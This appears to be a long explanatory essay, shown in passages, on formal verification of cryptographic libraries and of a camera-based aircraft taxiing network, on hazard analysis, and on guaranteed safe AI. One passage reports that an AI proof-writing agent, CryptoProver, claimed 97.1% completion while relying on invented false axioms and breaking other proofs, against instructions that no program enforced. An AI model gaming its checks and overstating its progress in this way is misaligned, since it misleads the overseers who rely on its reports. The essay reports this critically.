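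ML-KEM often needs the remainder after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the program multiplies by 1,290,168 instead (2³² divided by 3,329, rounded up) and drops the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient. For 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The theorem covers every input below 6,658. The limit matters because the constant is slightly too large. At 2,173,836, the quotient comes out as 653 instead of 652, and subtracting 2,173,837 from 2,173,836 gives a negative result, which this type of number can't represent. Every smaller input works, so a tester could try two million numbers in order without seeing the problem. Any function that calls this one has to keep the input below 6,658 for the theorem to apply.

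Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that the first release has complete proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, as used in test versions of Windows. The whole development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental. The proofs assume that the compiler, the translation tools and the hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions are correct. Like Apple's proofs, they don't cover leaks through running time.

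### What went wrong in libcrux

The company Cryspen makes a rival library, libcrux, whose documentation calls it "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of ARM computer. GitLab's advisory *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) attributes the fault to an "unverified fallback", code that stood in for a processor instruction where that instruction was unavailable. The fallback corrupted SHA-3 hashes, which spoiled the keys and signatures computed from them.

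Symbolic Software, another firm that sells cryptographic services, published four more defects in February 2026 in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*. One was in Cryspen's encryption library hpke-rs, which uses a counter to number messages so that no two use the same one-time value. The counter had 32 bits, but the program checked it against a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1, which it could never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages it would silently return to zero and repeat old values, which can expose the messages. Symbolic Software concedes that formal verification is not meant to catch defects like these four.

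Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He admits the faulty fallback, which he wrote himself, and a bug in an unverified wrapper. He writes that not all of libcrux has proofs yet, but that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also recalls that HACL*, an older library he worked on, twice had errors in its specifications, so the developers had to change both code and proofs.

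*Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports two places where the library's ML-DSA code broke the official standard, one of them a security check that never took effect. Cryspen fixed both on 4 March. The paper also reports a problem with the proofs. A proof tool can't analyze the processor itself, so developers write axioms that describe what each special instruction does. Symbolic Software found an incorrect description that made some of these axioms false, and anything proved from a false axiom may be false too. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides strongly with the critic, repeats the critic's own count of 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in verified code.

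Independent databases confirm that many of the defects were real. GCVE (2026) lists several fixes and credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with first reporting two of the problems. RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026) describes a function that discarded its first block of output when a program asked for more than 168 bytes (136 in another version). In May, OSV's *Potential Panic in AVX2 SHAKE-256* (2026) added a crash that affects programs calling a fast hash function outside ML-KEM with certain output lengths. A proof that holds only for certain inputs, like the one for remainders, would allow this kind of failure when a new caller passes other inputs.

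The record of how Cryspen handled the first bug is more favorable to Cryspen than its critic's account. Symbolic Software writes that Cryspen asked for the advisory to name an internal component, which few users would notice. In the GitHub discussion (2025), a Cryspen developer proposed text naming both affected libraries, and another contributor then suggested filing it under the internal component. Still, flyingpenguin quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Since February 2026, Cryspen has promised in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

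Verification is still useful, since most of the reported defects lay outside the proofs. But when a whole library is labeled "verified", a hospital's auditor still needs to know which functions have proofs, for which inputs and on which processors, and which axioms the proofs use. Microsoft's developers get a web page showing this information for each verified function, and other suppliers could reasonably provide the same.

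### When AI systems write the proofs

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so engineers can use an AI system to write proofs without trusting it. Early in the SymCrypt project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. An AI agent can now formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. They don't estimate how much of the time saved is due to AI, because their other tools also improved.

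*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system in which the coding agent Claude Code writes proofs and a verifier called Verus checks them. CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. The library's own developers had reported a five-month effort by three people. This comparison overstates the saving, because CryptoProver started with finished contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, but the saving is still large.

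After 52 hours of running time and $1,452, an earlier version of the system reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was required. The researchers checked by hand and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, ten of which were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced them. A program did enforce the ban on changing the specification, and that ban held in all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues now run eight automatic checks, including one that rejects new axioms. The same AI model, started afresh, proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

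In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because writing a program and its proof together takes less work. But CryptoProver left the existing programs unchanged, and Ho and colleagues also verify Rust code as its programmers wrote it. If prices keep falling, an aircraft maker or a hospital supplier could afford proofs for much of its ordinary software, but it would still need a precise specification of what that software should do. Cryptographers have official standards that an engineer can copy into Lean almost line by line. Nobody has written such a standard for keeping an aircraft on a taxiway using camera images.

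### A contract for the network, and certificates

For the aircraft, engineers can start from the safety rule and work out how large the network's errors may be. In a much simplified model, the controller removes a fifth of the distance it believes the plane to be from the centreline at each step. If the true distance is *e* metres and the network's estimate is wrong by *w*, the new distance is

*e* − 0.2(*e* + *w*) = 0.8*e* − 0.2*w*.

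If neither *e* nor *w* exceeds 1.5 m in either direction, the new distance is at most 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 m. So a plane that starts within Boeing's 1.5 m limit stays within it as long as the network's error never exceeds 1.5 m. This bound on the error is the network's contract, and the assume-guarantee rule combines it with the proofs about the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives such contracts automatically for a model of TaxiNet and uses them to monitor the network.

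*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* reports that TaxiNet's average error was 1.185 m on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing, so a contract that limits every error to 1.5 m looks unrealistic. Once the network breaks its contract, the proof doesn't show how dangerous the plane has become.

The argument for the simplified plane uses a barrier function, here |*e*| − 1.5. A barrier function is zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or less to above zero. The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and gets smaller at every step. If the network makes no errors, *e*² is a Lyapunov function for the plane, because each step multiplies it by 0.64.

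Such a function may be impossible to write by hand for a real aircraft or power grid, but engineers can train a neural network to serve as the function and then use a verifier to check the conditions in every state within a range. Ammann wants her programme's tools to store and check these learned certificates routinely, because checking one takes far less work than finding it. But a certificate holds only for the equations of motion the engineers wrote, and an aircraft on a wet taxiway may move differently. A system that steers by camera also needs a limit on the camera network's errors, so the problem of the contract arises again.

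Certificates don't combine automatically either. Let *V*₁ measure how far the steering is from its target and *V*₂ how far the speed is from its own. If each is at its target, the other halves at every step. When they disturb each other, the new values might be

0.5*V*₁ + *cV*₂ and 0.5*V*₂ + *cV*₁.

Their sum is multiplied by 0.5 + *c* at every step. It shrinks by a tenth per step when *c* = 0.4 and grows by a tenth when *c* = 0.6, even though each part is stable on its own. Control engineers call such limits on how much parts can disturb each other small-gain conditions, and somebody has to prove the condition for each pair of parts.

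### A monitor and a simple backup

Another way to deal with a network that nobody can verify is to take control away from it in time. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design for this purpose in the 1990s. A complicated controller normally runs the system, but a verified monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't recover from.

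The HACMS researchers built something similar in the programme's last phase, a monitor that overrode the other software whenever the aircraft was about to leave a permitted area. They proved that the monitor on the Little Bird helicopter was correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. In the demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

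On the taxiway, the backup could simply brake. A plane moving at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 12.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the plane may roll another 5 m before the brakes come on. With its nose 10 degrees off the centreline and its heading unchanged, it drifts sideways by

17.5 × sin 10° = 3.0 m.

To keep the plane within 8 m of the centreline, the monitor has to brake when the plane is 5 m away. At 35 degrees, the plane drifts 10 m, so the monitor would brake too late even if the plane started on the centreline. The monitor therefore also has to limit the heading or the speed.

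The safety argument now depends on the monitor, the braking program, the brakes themselves and an independent measurement of the plane's position, with no guarantee required about the neural network. The measurement must be independent because a monitor that relied on TaxiNet's estimates would have the same position errors as the controller. Satellite navigation could supply it if it is accurate enough, but that would raise the question of why the plane needs the camera. A backup must also leave the system somewhere safe, and a plane that stops on a runway crossing may be in more danger than one that is 6 m off the centreline.

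### From test errors to the risk of leaving the taxiway

If the network can't meet a strict contract and there is no independent position sensor, engineers can still estimate how often the whole system fails. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* does this for TaxiNet without analysing the network's internals. It divides the plane's position into five bands (the centre, two on the left and two on the right) and its heading into straight, left and right. This gives 15 combinations, plus error states for positions more than 8 m off centre or headings more than 35 degrees off straight.

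The camera and the network are then replaced by a table of how often the network gets each case wrong. For the heading, the 11,108 test images give these counts:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

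The percentages become the probabilities of a chain of random steps. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the tables, the controller steers left, right or straight ahead, and the plane moves to its next position and heading.

When a plane is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network gets the position right with probability 0.842 and wrongly reports that the plane points left with probability 0.304. Both happen with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, and the controller then turns right unnecessarily. Rarer combinations of errors raise the probability of a right turn to 0.266.

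The plane is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. There is a 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036 probability that the network reports the plane as on the centreline and pointing left. If it does, the controller turns right again and the heading passes 35 degrees. Including rarer combinations, the chance of a second bad turn is 0.037, so the probability of two in a row is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. If the network made no errors, the model would never reach an error state.

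PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all such sequences. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because it uses only the table of errors.

The same study adds a monitor that checks the values inside the network. From 5,554 other images, the researchers extracted patterns of values associated with large errors. When one of these patterns appears, the system takes another picture, and it stops trying after ten rejected pictures in a row. The monitor passed 82.1% of the test images, and on those the network got the heading right 76% of the time instead of 70%. In the two-step example, this lowers the chance of turning too far from about 1% to 0.4%.

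On these figures, ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But this assumes that the rejections are independent. If the monitor rejects a picture because the morning is dim, it will probably reject the next one too, so the system may give up far more often than the model predicts.

The main calculation makes the same assumption. It treats each error as independent of the last, and errors in position as independent of errors in heading. It also assumes the plane will meet the same mixture of light and weather as the test images. The researchers tried to use a second tool to allow for chance variation in the counts, but it could handle a horizon of only four steps within a two-hour limit.

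### Bright light and dim light

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* tests how much the mixture matters by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark groups, each with its own table of errors. The network gets the heading right in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The study then calculates the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps, assuming the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

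| Light during the 40 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random in every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using one table for all the images, as in the earlier study. This assumes that the light on the taxiway changes at random from one moment to the next, so the resulting figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An airport that let the plane steer itself only in bright light would get most of the benefit of a better network without retraining, but a 3% chance of an error within 40 steps is still much too high for an aircraft.

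When nobody knows the order of bright and dark stretches in advance, a composition rule gives an upper limit on the chance of an error. If the chance in each stretch is at most 1%, the chance of any error over 20 stretches is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The rule holds only if each stretch, whatever the light, leaves the plane in a state that the next one allows for.

An engineer at another airport can reuse the model checker, the composition rule, and the models of the controller and the plane. The engineer has to make new error tables, using pictures taken at that airport in every kind of light and weather in which the plane will taxi.

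## What each sector has to supply

Besides new tables of errors, engineers who take the same tools to another industry need a list of the harms that count, the operating conditions, a model of the surroundings and an acceptable failure rate. General tools don't supply these or determine who may decide them. A model checker can calculate that a plane has a 3% chance of an error within 40 steps, but people have to decide whether that is too high.

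| | Taxiing aircraft | Credit scoring | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Injury, damage to the aircraft or to property | Wrongful refusals, unaffordable loans, losses for the bank | A wrong dose, a missed treatment, a test result that nobody follows up |
| Operating conditions | Speed, light, weather, runway surface and markings | Kinds of loan and applicant, state of the economy | Wards, length and quality of the notes |
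| Model of the surroundings | How the plane rolls, steers and brakes | How borrowers' finances change after the loan | What family doctors and patients do with the summary |
| Acceptable rate of failure | Limits by severity | No widely accepted figure | No widely accepted figure |
| Who decides | Aviation authorities, on evidence from manufacturers | Lawmakers, supervisors and the bank itself | Unsettled |

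Research tools start from content that the sector supplies. For example, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* derives the network's contract automatically, but from two safety properties that the industry partner provided.

### Working back from an accident

Hazard analysis starts with possible accidents and works back to what each part of a system must do. One common method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Engineers have used it in aerospace, defence and nuclear power, according to the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook.

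First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent. For a flight test of an aircraft controlled by a neural network, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) includes injury or death, damage to property on the ground and damage to the aircraft. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. For an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the hazard as exceeding the allowed distance from the centreline, after which the plane could run off the side of the runway. It also fixes the operating conditions as 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind, so taxiing in a crosswind would require a new analysis.

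In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of what controls what. The controller sends commands to the nose wheel, and the camera and the network send back estimates of the plane's position.

The third step looks for unsafe control actions. STPA recognises four kinds, shown here for the command "steer left":

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The plane drifts to the right and the controller doesn't steer back |
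| The controller gives it and causes a hazard | The plane is already left of the centreline |
| The timing or order is wrong | The controller steers back only after a wheel has left the pavement |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller keeps turning after the plane has reached the centreline |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that a control action becomes unsafe only in a particular context, so the analysts have to record the context each time.

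In the fourth step, they look for ways each unsafe command could arise and ways a correct command could fail to work. Hidden centreline markings or errors in the network could lead to an unsafe command, and a correct command could fail because the nose wheel skids on the wet runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates the starting positions from which TaxiNet gets the plane into trouble. These positions cover a larger area to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a wider view of the runway when the plane starts from the left. The network also mistook another runway marking for the centreline.

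Each of these scenarios becomes a requirement. The network's error must not exceed a stated limit for more than a stated number of frames in a row, on either side of the centreline. If the markings disappear, the plane must brake. The test images must include every kind of marking at the airports where the plane will taxi. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) similarly starts with the goal of avoiding runway excursions and derives requirements for the perception function, then for the network's estimate of the cross-track error.

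STPA can show that a limit is necessary, but it doesn't calculate probabilities, so those have to come from another source. In every study the survey covers, STPA also treats a whole component as its smallest unit, so it can't explain what goes wrong inside a network. It takes a lot of expert labour, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

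The results also depend on whom the analysts ask. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) defines a loss as the violation or disregard of something a stakeholder values. If the bank consults only its shareholders, it will list bad loans and leave out wrongful refusals. In the hospital, even a safety device can produce an unsafe control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The medicine filter could do that if a newly prescribed blood thinner is in the pharmacy's system but not yet in the notes.

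### One error in a million

Suppose a network gets one decision in a million wrong. TaxiNet is nowhere near that good, since it misjudges the heading in about 30% of Boeing's test images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the expected number of errors is

108,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.108 an hour,

or one every nine hours or so. A bank that makes 100,000 lending decisions a year can expect

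100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years.

In aviation, engineers can compare the first figure with existing limits. European guidance for large aeroplanes sets a limit for each class of failure severity, as an average per flight hour. The American limits are the same for the three most severe classes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | 0.108 exceeds it by a factor of |
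|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 108 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10,800 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | about 1 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 108 million |

Planes taxi for only part of a flight. Twelve minutes of taxiing in a two-hour flight would lower all these factors tenfold, which is not nearly enough.

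Testing alone also cannot confirm the strictest limit. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is only probable because a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a test of three million miles.

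But whether wrong frames cause a failure depends on how many occur in a row. In the simplified model of the aircraft, the controller moves the plane a fifth of the estimated distance back towards the centreline after each estimate. If the plane is on the centreline and one estimate is wrong by 5 m, the plane moves 1 m to the side. If the following estimates are correct, it returns to 0.8 m, then 0.64 m, and never breaks Boeing's 1.5 m rule. If instead the second estimate is also wrong by 5 m, the plane is 1.8 m off, which breaks the rule. If the error persists, the plane ends up nearly 5 m from the centreline.

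If errors were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare. The probability that they start at a given frame would be 10⁻¹⁸, which comes to about 10⁻¹³ an hour, well within the limit for catastrophes. But a confusing runway marking doesn't vanish after one frame. At 25 knots, the plane moves 43 cm between frames, so a marking that misleads the network over 39 m of runway spoils 90 frames in a row. If all the errors came in such runs, the same average rate would mean

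0.108 / 90 = 0.0012 runs an hour,

or three seconds of bad steering about every 830 hours. That is above even the limit for minor failures. An error rate of one in a million is therefore compatible with 10⁻¹³ an hour or with 10⁻³, and the mathematics can't settle which. The engineers need pictures in sequence from real runways, and somebody has to classify how severe it is to leave this particular runway at 25 knots.

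Redundancy has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that two sensors that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. A second camera adds little at dusk, for example, because the low light affects both cameras.

The bank's arithmetic is simpler but harder to interpret. Each decision concerns a different person, so later decisions don't correct earlier mistakes, and a wrongly refused applicant suffers the full harm unless she appeals. Errors are also hard to define, because a score of 5% default risk may have been right even if the borrower defaults. A model that misjudges 4% of borrowers gets 4,000 in 100,000 wrong, so one more error every ten years makes no difference. A limit of one in a million might be sensible for a different failure, such as scoring the wrong person's file.

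The bank's errors can also come in runs. If a faulty form causes 500 wrong refusals in one afternoon, the bank uses up 5,000 years of its allowance. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. Such a curve would suit the bank better than an average, but someone would have to decide how 500 wrong refusals compare with one ruinous loan.

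### What is a complete summary?

The hospital can't set a limit for incomplete summaries until it has defined a complete one. It could begin with the rule that every medicine in the draft appears in the notes. If D is the set of medicines in the draft and N the set in the notes, the rule is

D ⊆ N.

This rule is too weak, because a blank page satisfies it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports the same flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong. The specification, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, required every element of the result to be in both lists, without repeats. An empty list always meets that requirement. Lahiri's repair also requires every element that is in both lists to be in the result.

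For the hospital, the same repair gives D = N, so the draft has to list an antibiotic that the doctors stopped on the second day. The hospital might restrict the rule to medicines that the patient should take at home, but deciding which ones those are requires clinical judgement. The restriction may also be wrong, because if the doctors stopped the antibiotic after an allergic reaction, it could be the most important medicine in the summary.

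A more ambitious definition would call a summary complete if a family doctor who reads only the summary treats the patient as well as one who reads all the notes. This is close to what people mean, but verifying it would require a mathematical model of the doctor and of the patient's future health. Dalrymple and colleagues give a medical example, but they describe its specification (precise diagnosis and effective treatment) and its world model ("a model of the human body") only in prose. They acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with borderline cases, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

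Hospitals could use a checklist of headings instead. A checklist is easy to verify, but it is a proxy, and proxies tend to fail once somebody optimises for them (Goodhart's law). A model trained to fill in every heading might write "no known allergies" whenever the notes don't mention any.

Lahiri suggests measuring a specification's quality by whether it is sound, meaning that it accepts every correct example, and complete, meaning that it rejects deliberately spoiled ones. The hospital could take good summaries, delete one item from each and count how many the specification rejects. But someone has to decide which deletions matter, and the two clinicians in the OmitEHR study agreed on only half of the omissions that either considered meaningful. The hospital can still write useful rules for parts of the problem, such as requiring the draft to include every allergy in a certain field of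 the record, but no agreed list of such rules would make the specification complete.

### General tools with room for sector content

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious case for general methods. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that the cost per system can fall with use, because a good specification and verifier can serve many systems, while a developer who relies on testing has to run a full set of tests on each new one. This seems right within one sector. The developer of a second aircraft could reuse the first one's specification, but a bank would need its own specification and could reuse only the verifier.

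They write that the right specification depends on the field, and that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. They see an advantage in having to write down the assumptions, because regulators and outsiders can then challenge those assumptions.

The British funding agency ARIA has paid for much of the work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which first concentrated on controlling physical systems. The programme changed direction in November 2025. Its director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so fast that he no longer saw much value in funding specialised ones. The programme would instead build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, covering software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. His first idea for a demonstration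 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

In May 2026, Ammann set out plans for a common mathematical language in which engineers could express the modelling languages of many fields, such as differential equations or models of random processes. She compares it to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. The comparison is apt because an airline and a hospital can use the same database software, but each has to design and fill its own tables. She lists possible applications including aircraft flight dynamics, medical-device controllers and the integration of health records, but the programme is starting with cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the shift to the urgency of the threat and faster feedback in information technology. It also helps that software often has a precise specification already,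 so early results may not show how well the tools work where nobody has written one.

A second ARIA programme, *Scaling Trust*, builds tools that let AI agents with different owners make and enforce agreements, using cryptography and secure hardware. Its budget is nearly £50 million, according to the programme page. Under the programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme succeeds if the tools work across fields and tasks. In one possible design, an agent turns its user's wishes into a security policy and then into an ideal functionality, which is an incorruptible trusted party in Canetti's theory. Other components then find a protocol that can replace this trusted party. The thesis lists as an open question whether agents can turn vague wishes into a formal policy at all.

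In one of its examples, a loan applicant could share her financial history with a lender and receive proof that the lender deleted it after the decision. The same deletion protocol would work for medical records. But a lender may have a legal duty to keep some records, and a refused applicant may need them for a complaint, so people who know lending have to set the retention period.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

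Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Accidents can result from interactions between components that all work as intended. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, for example, most likely because sensors in its legs registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines about 40 m above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the jolt. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, arguing that the conditions around a control loop can lead to a loss even when every component in the loop works properly.

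If Leveson is right, nobody can certify a vision network as safe without considering how and where it will be used. A network that is safe on an aircraft taxiing at 10 knots on a dry runway may be dangerous at 25 knots in the rain.

Supporters of general tools can reply that a proof can cover interactions too, if the model includes them. Dalrymple and colleagues even prefer to specify the whole system, because this is often easier. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a person, while nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The two sides hardly disagree on this point. Leveson's argument is strong against certifying parts in isolation but weak against sharing tools, since STPA is itself a general method that several industries apply to their own hazards.

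### Can anyone model the surroundings?

More fundamentally, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world need models that don't exist, especially of human bodies and minds. Even with such a model, he says, nobody could measure a person's body precisely enough to use it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal to prove DNA sequences harmless would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

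One reply is that the critics are attacking too strong a claim. Agustín Martinez Suñe points out that guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can contain probabilities. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 45. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for more.

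In the taxiway example, a plane whose heading is 10 degrees off drifts 3 m sideways before it stops, so the monitor brakes when the plane is 5 m from the centreline to keep it within the 8 m limit. Suppose the engineers know only that the brakes work at least half as well on a wet surface. The plane then needs up to 30 m to stop and drifts up to 5.2 m, so the monitor has to brake at 2.8 m instead. The guarantee still holds, although the plane will often stop unnecessarily. If the engineers can promise only a fifth of the original braking, the drift could reach 11.7 m, which exceeds the limit even if the plane starts on the centreline, so the monitor would have to keep it parked.

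A sound model can therefore be useless if it allows for too much. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. He thinks the approach suits closed, well-understood settings, not natural language, and wants to see a demonstration. His scepticism looks too strong for braking, because engineers can measure how tyres behave on wet concrete. It looks justified for discharge summaries, because a sound model of the family doctor would have to allow for the doctor misreading any sentence, so no summary would count as safe.

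A world model can also be slightly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in a million and 108,000 steps an hour, that is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^108,000 = 0.90.

Even a perfect proof would then guarantee only a 90% chance of getting through the hour. The true chance could be much higher, but the proof wouldn't show it.

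Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, defends a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's post. For machines that make DNA, he would have a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. The verified part of the system would only have to refuse everything else, so nobody would need to model the human body. The 2024 paper goes further and has an AI system verify the risk of any given sequence. Omohundro's version is more convincing because the board supplies the biological knowledge and the lock only has to enforce its list. The same lock could also restrict a hospital's drafting system to approved models.

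Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Commitments, attestation and proofs of inference help answer this question, at least for software. Ammann's programme treats it as a research problem. Shared tools have probably made more progress on this objection than on any other.

### Help from AI with the specification

If AI systems could write good specifications, the sector-specific work might shrink. Lahiri calls this intent formalization, translating what a user wants into something a program can check. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or keeping none. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly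 evaluated from 40% to 84%. In another experiment, language models wrote conditions that the outputs of Java programs should meet, and these conditions caught one in eight known bugs.

The same technique could help the bank with its rule that a higher income, all else equal, never lowers the score. Suppose the model's inputs include income, debts and the ratio of debts to income. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £6,000, a ratio of 0.2. If her income were £40,000, "all else equal" could mean that she still owes £6,000, or that the ratio is still 0.2 and she owes £8,000. A verifier will prove either version. A tool that showed both cases to the bank's staff would make them choose between the two versions before they paid for a proof of the wrong one.

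Language models can also help with hazard analysis, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposes. They could suggest scenarios that tired analysts miss, such as a runway marking that looks like the centreline. Analysts would still have to throw out the irrelevant suggestions, and a long list would not prove that every hazard had been found.

Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small benchmark problems, and that it isn't clear what a condition on the output should look like for a machine-learning system. Above all, only the user can say whether a specification is right. Relying on the user works if that user is one programmer with a clear intention, but the users of a discharge summary are the physician who signs it, the family doctor who reads it and the patient it affects. A tool could show them pairs of summaries and record which ones they accept. This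 would reveal where they disagree much faster than a committee could, but the hospital would still have to decide whose answer to adopt.

AI therefore helps where people have already decided what they want and only need to write it down precisely. Where they haven't decided, the difficulty is political as much as technical. Ammann's programme includes research on how groups with different interests can deliberate about acceptable risks and combine their preferences by bargaining. Aviation authorities set their limits for severe failures long ago, but nobody has done the same for discharge summaries. A hospital that buys a system to draft them therefore sets its own limit, perhaps without writing it down.

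## Getting a shared component accepted in more than one sector

A hospital may have to set its own limit for incomplete summaries, but it can buy many of the parts around the model already approved by someone else. The same operating system can run on several types of aircraft, and the same security chip can go into bank cards and passports. To avoid testing these parts from scratch for every new product, certification bodies have spent decades working out how much of the existing evidence still applies.

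### Certificates for security products

The US standard FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts, hashes and signs data. An independent laboratory tests the module, and the US standards institute NIST and a Canadian partner issue the validation certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and buyers in other sectors often ask for them.

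A certificate applies to one version of a module, in a stated configuration, on the computers where the laboratory tested it. The maker may declare that the same software works on another computer, but NIST doesn't vouch for that. This caution is sensible because faults can be limited to particular computers. For example, libcrux produced wrong keys and signatures only on certain ARM computers.

The certificate also covers only approved algorithms. The hash function SHA-256 and the signature scheme ML-DSA are on the approved list, but no general-purpose zero-knowledge proof system is. A company that sells proofs of inference could therefore get its signature code validated, but not its proof system.

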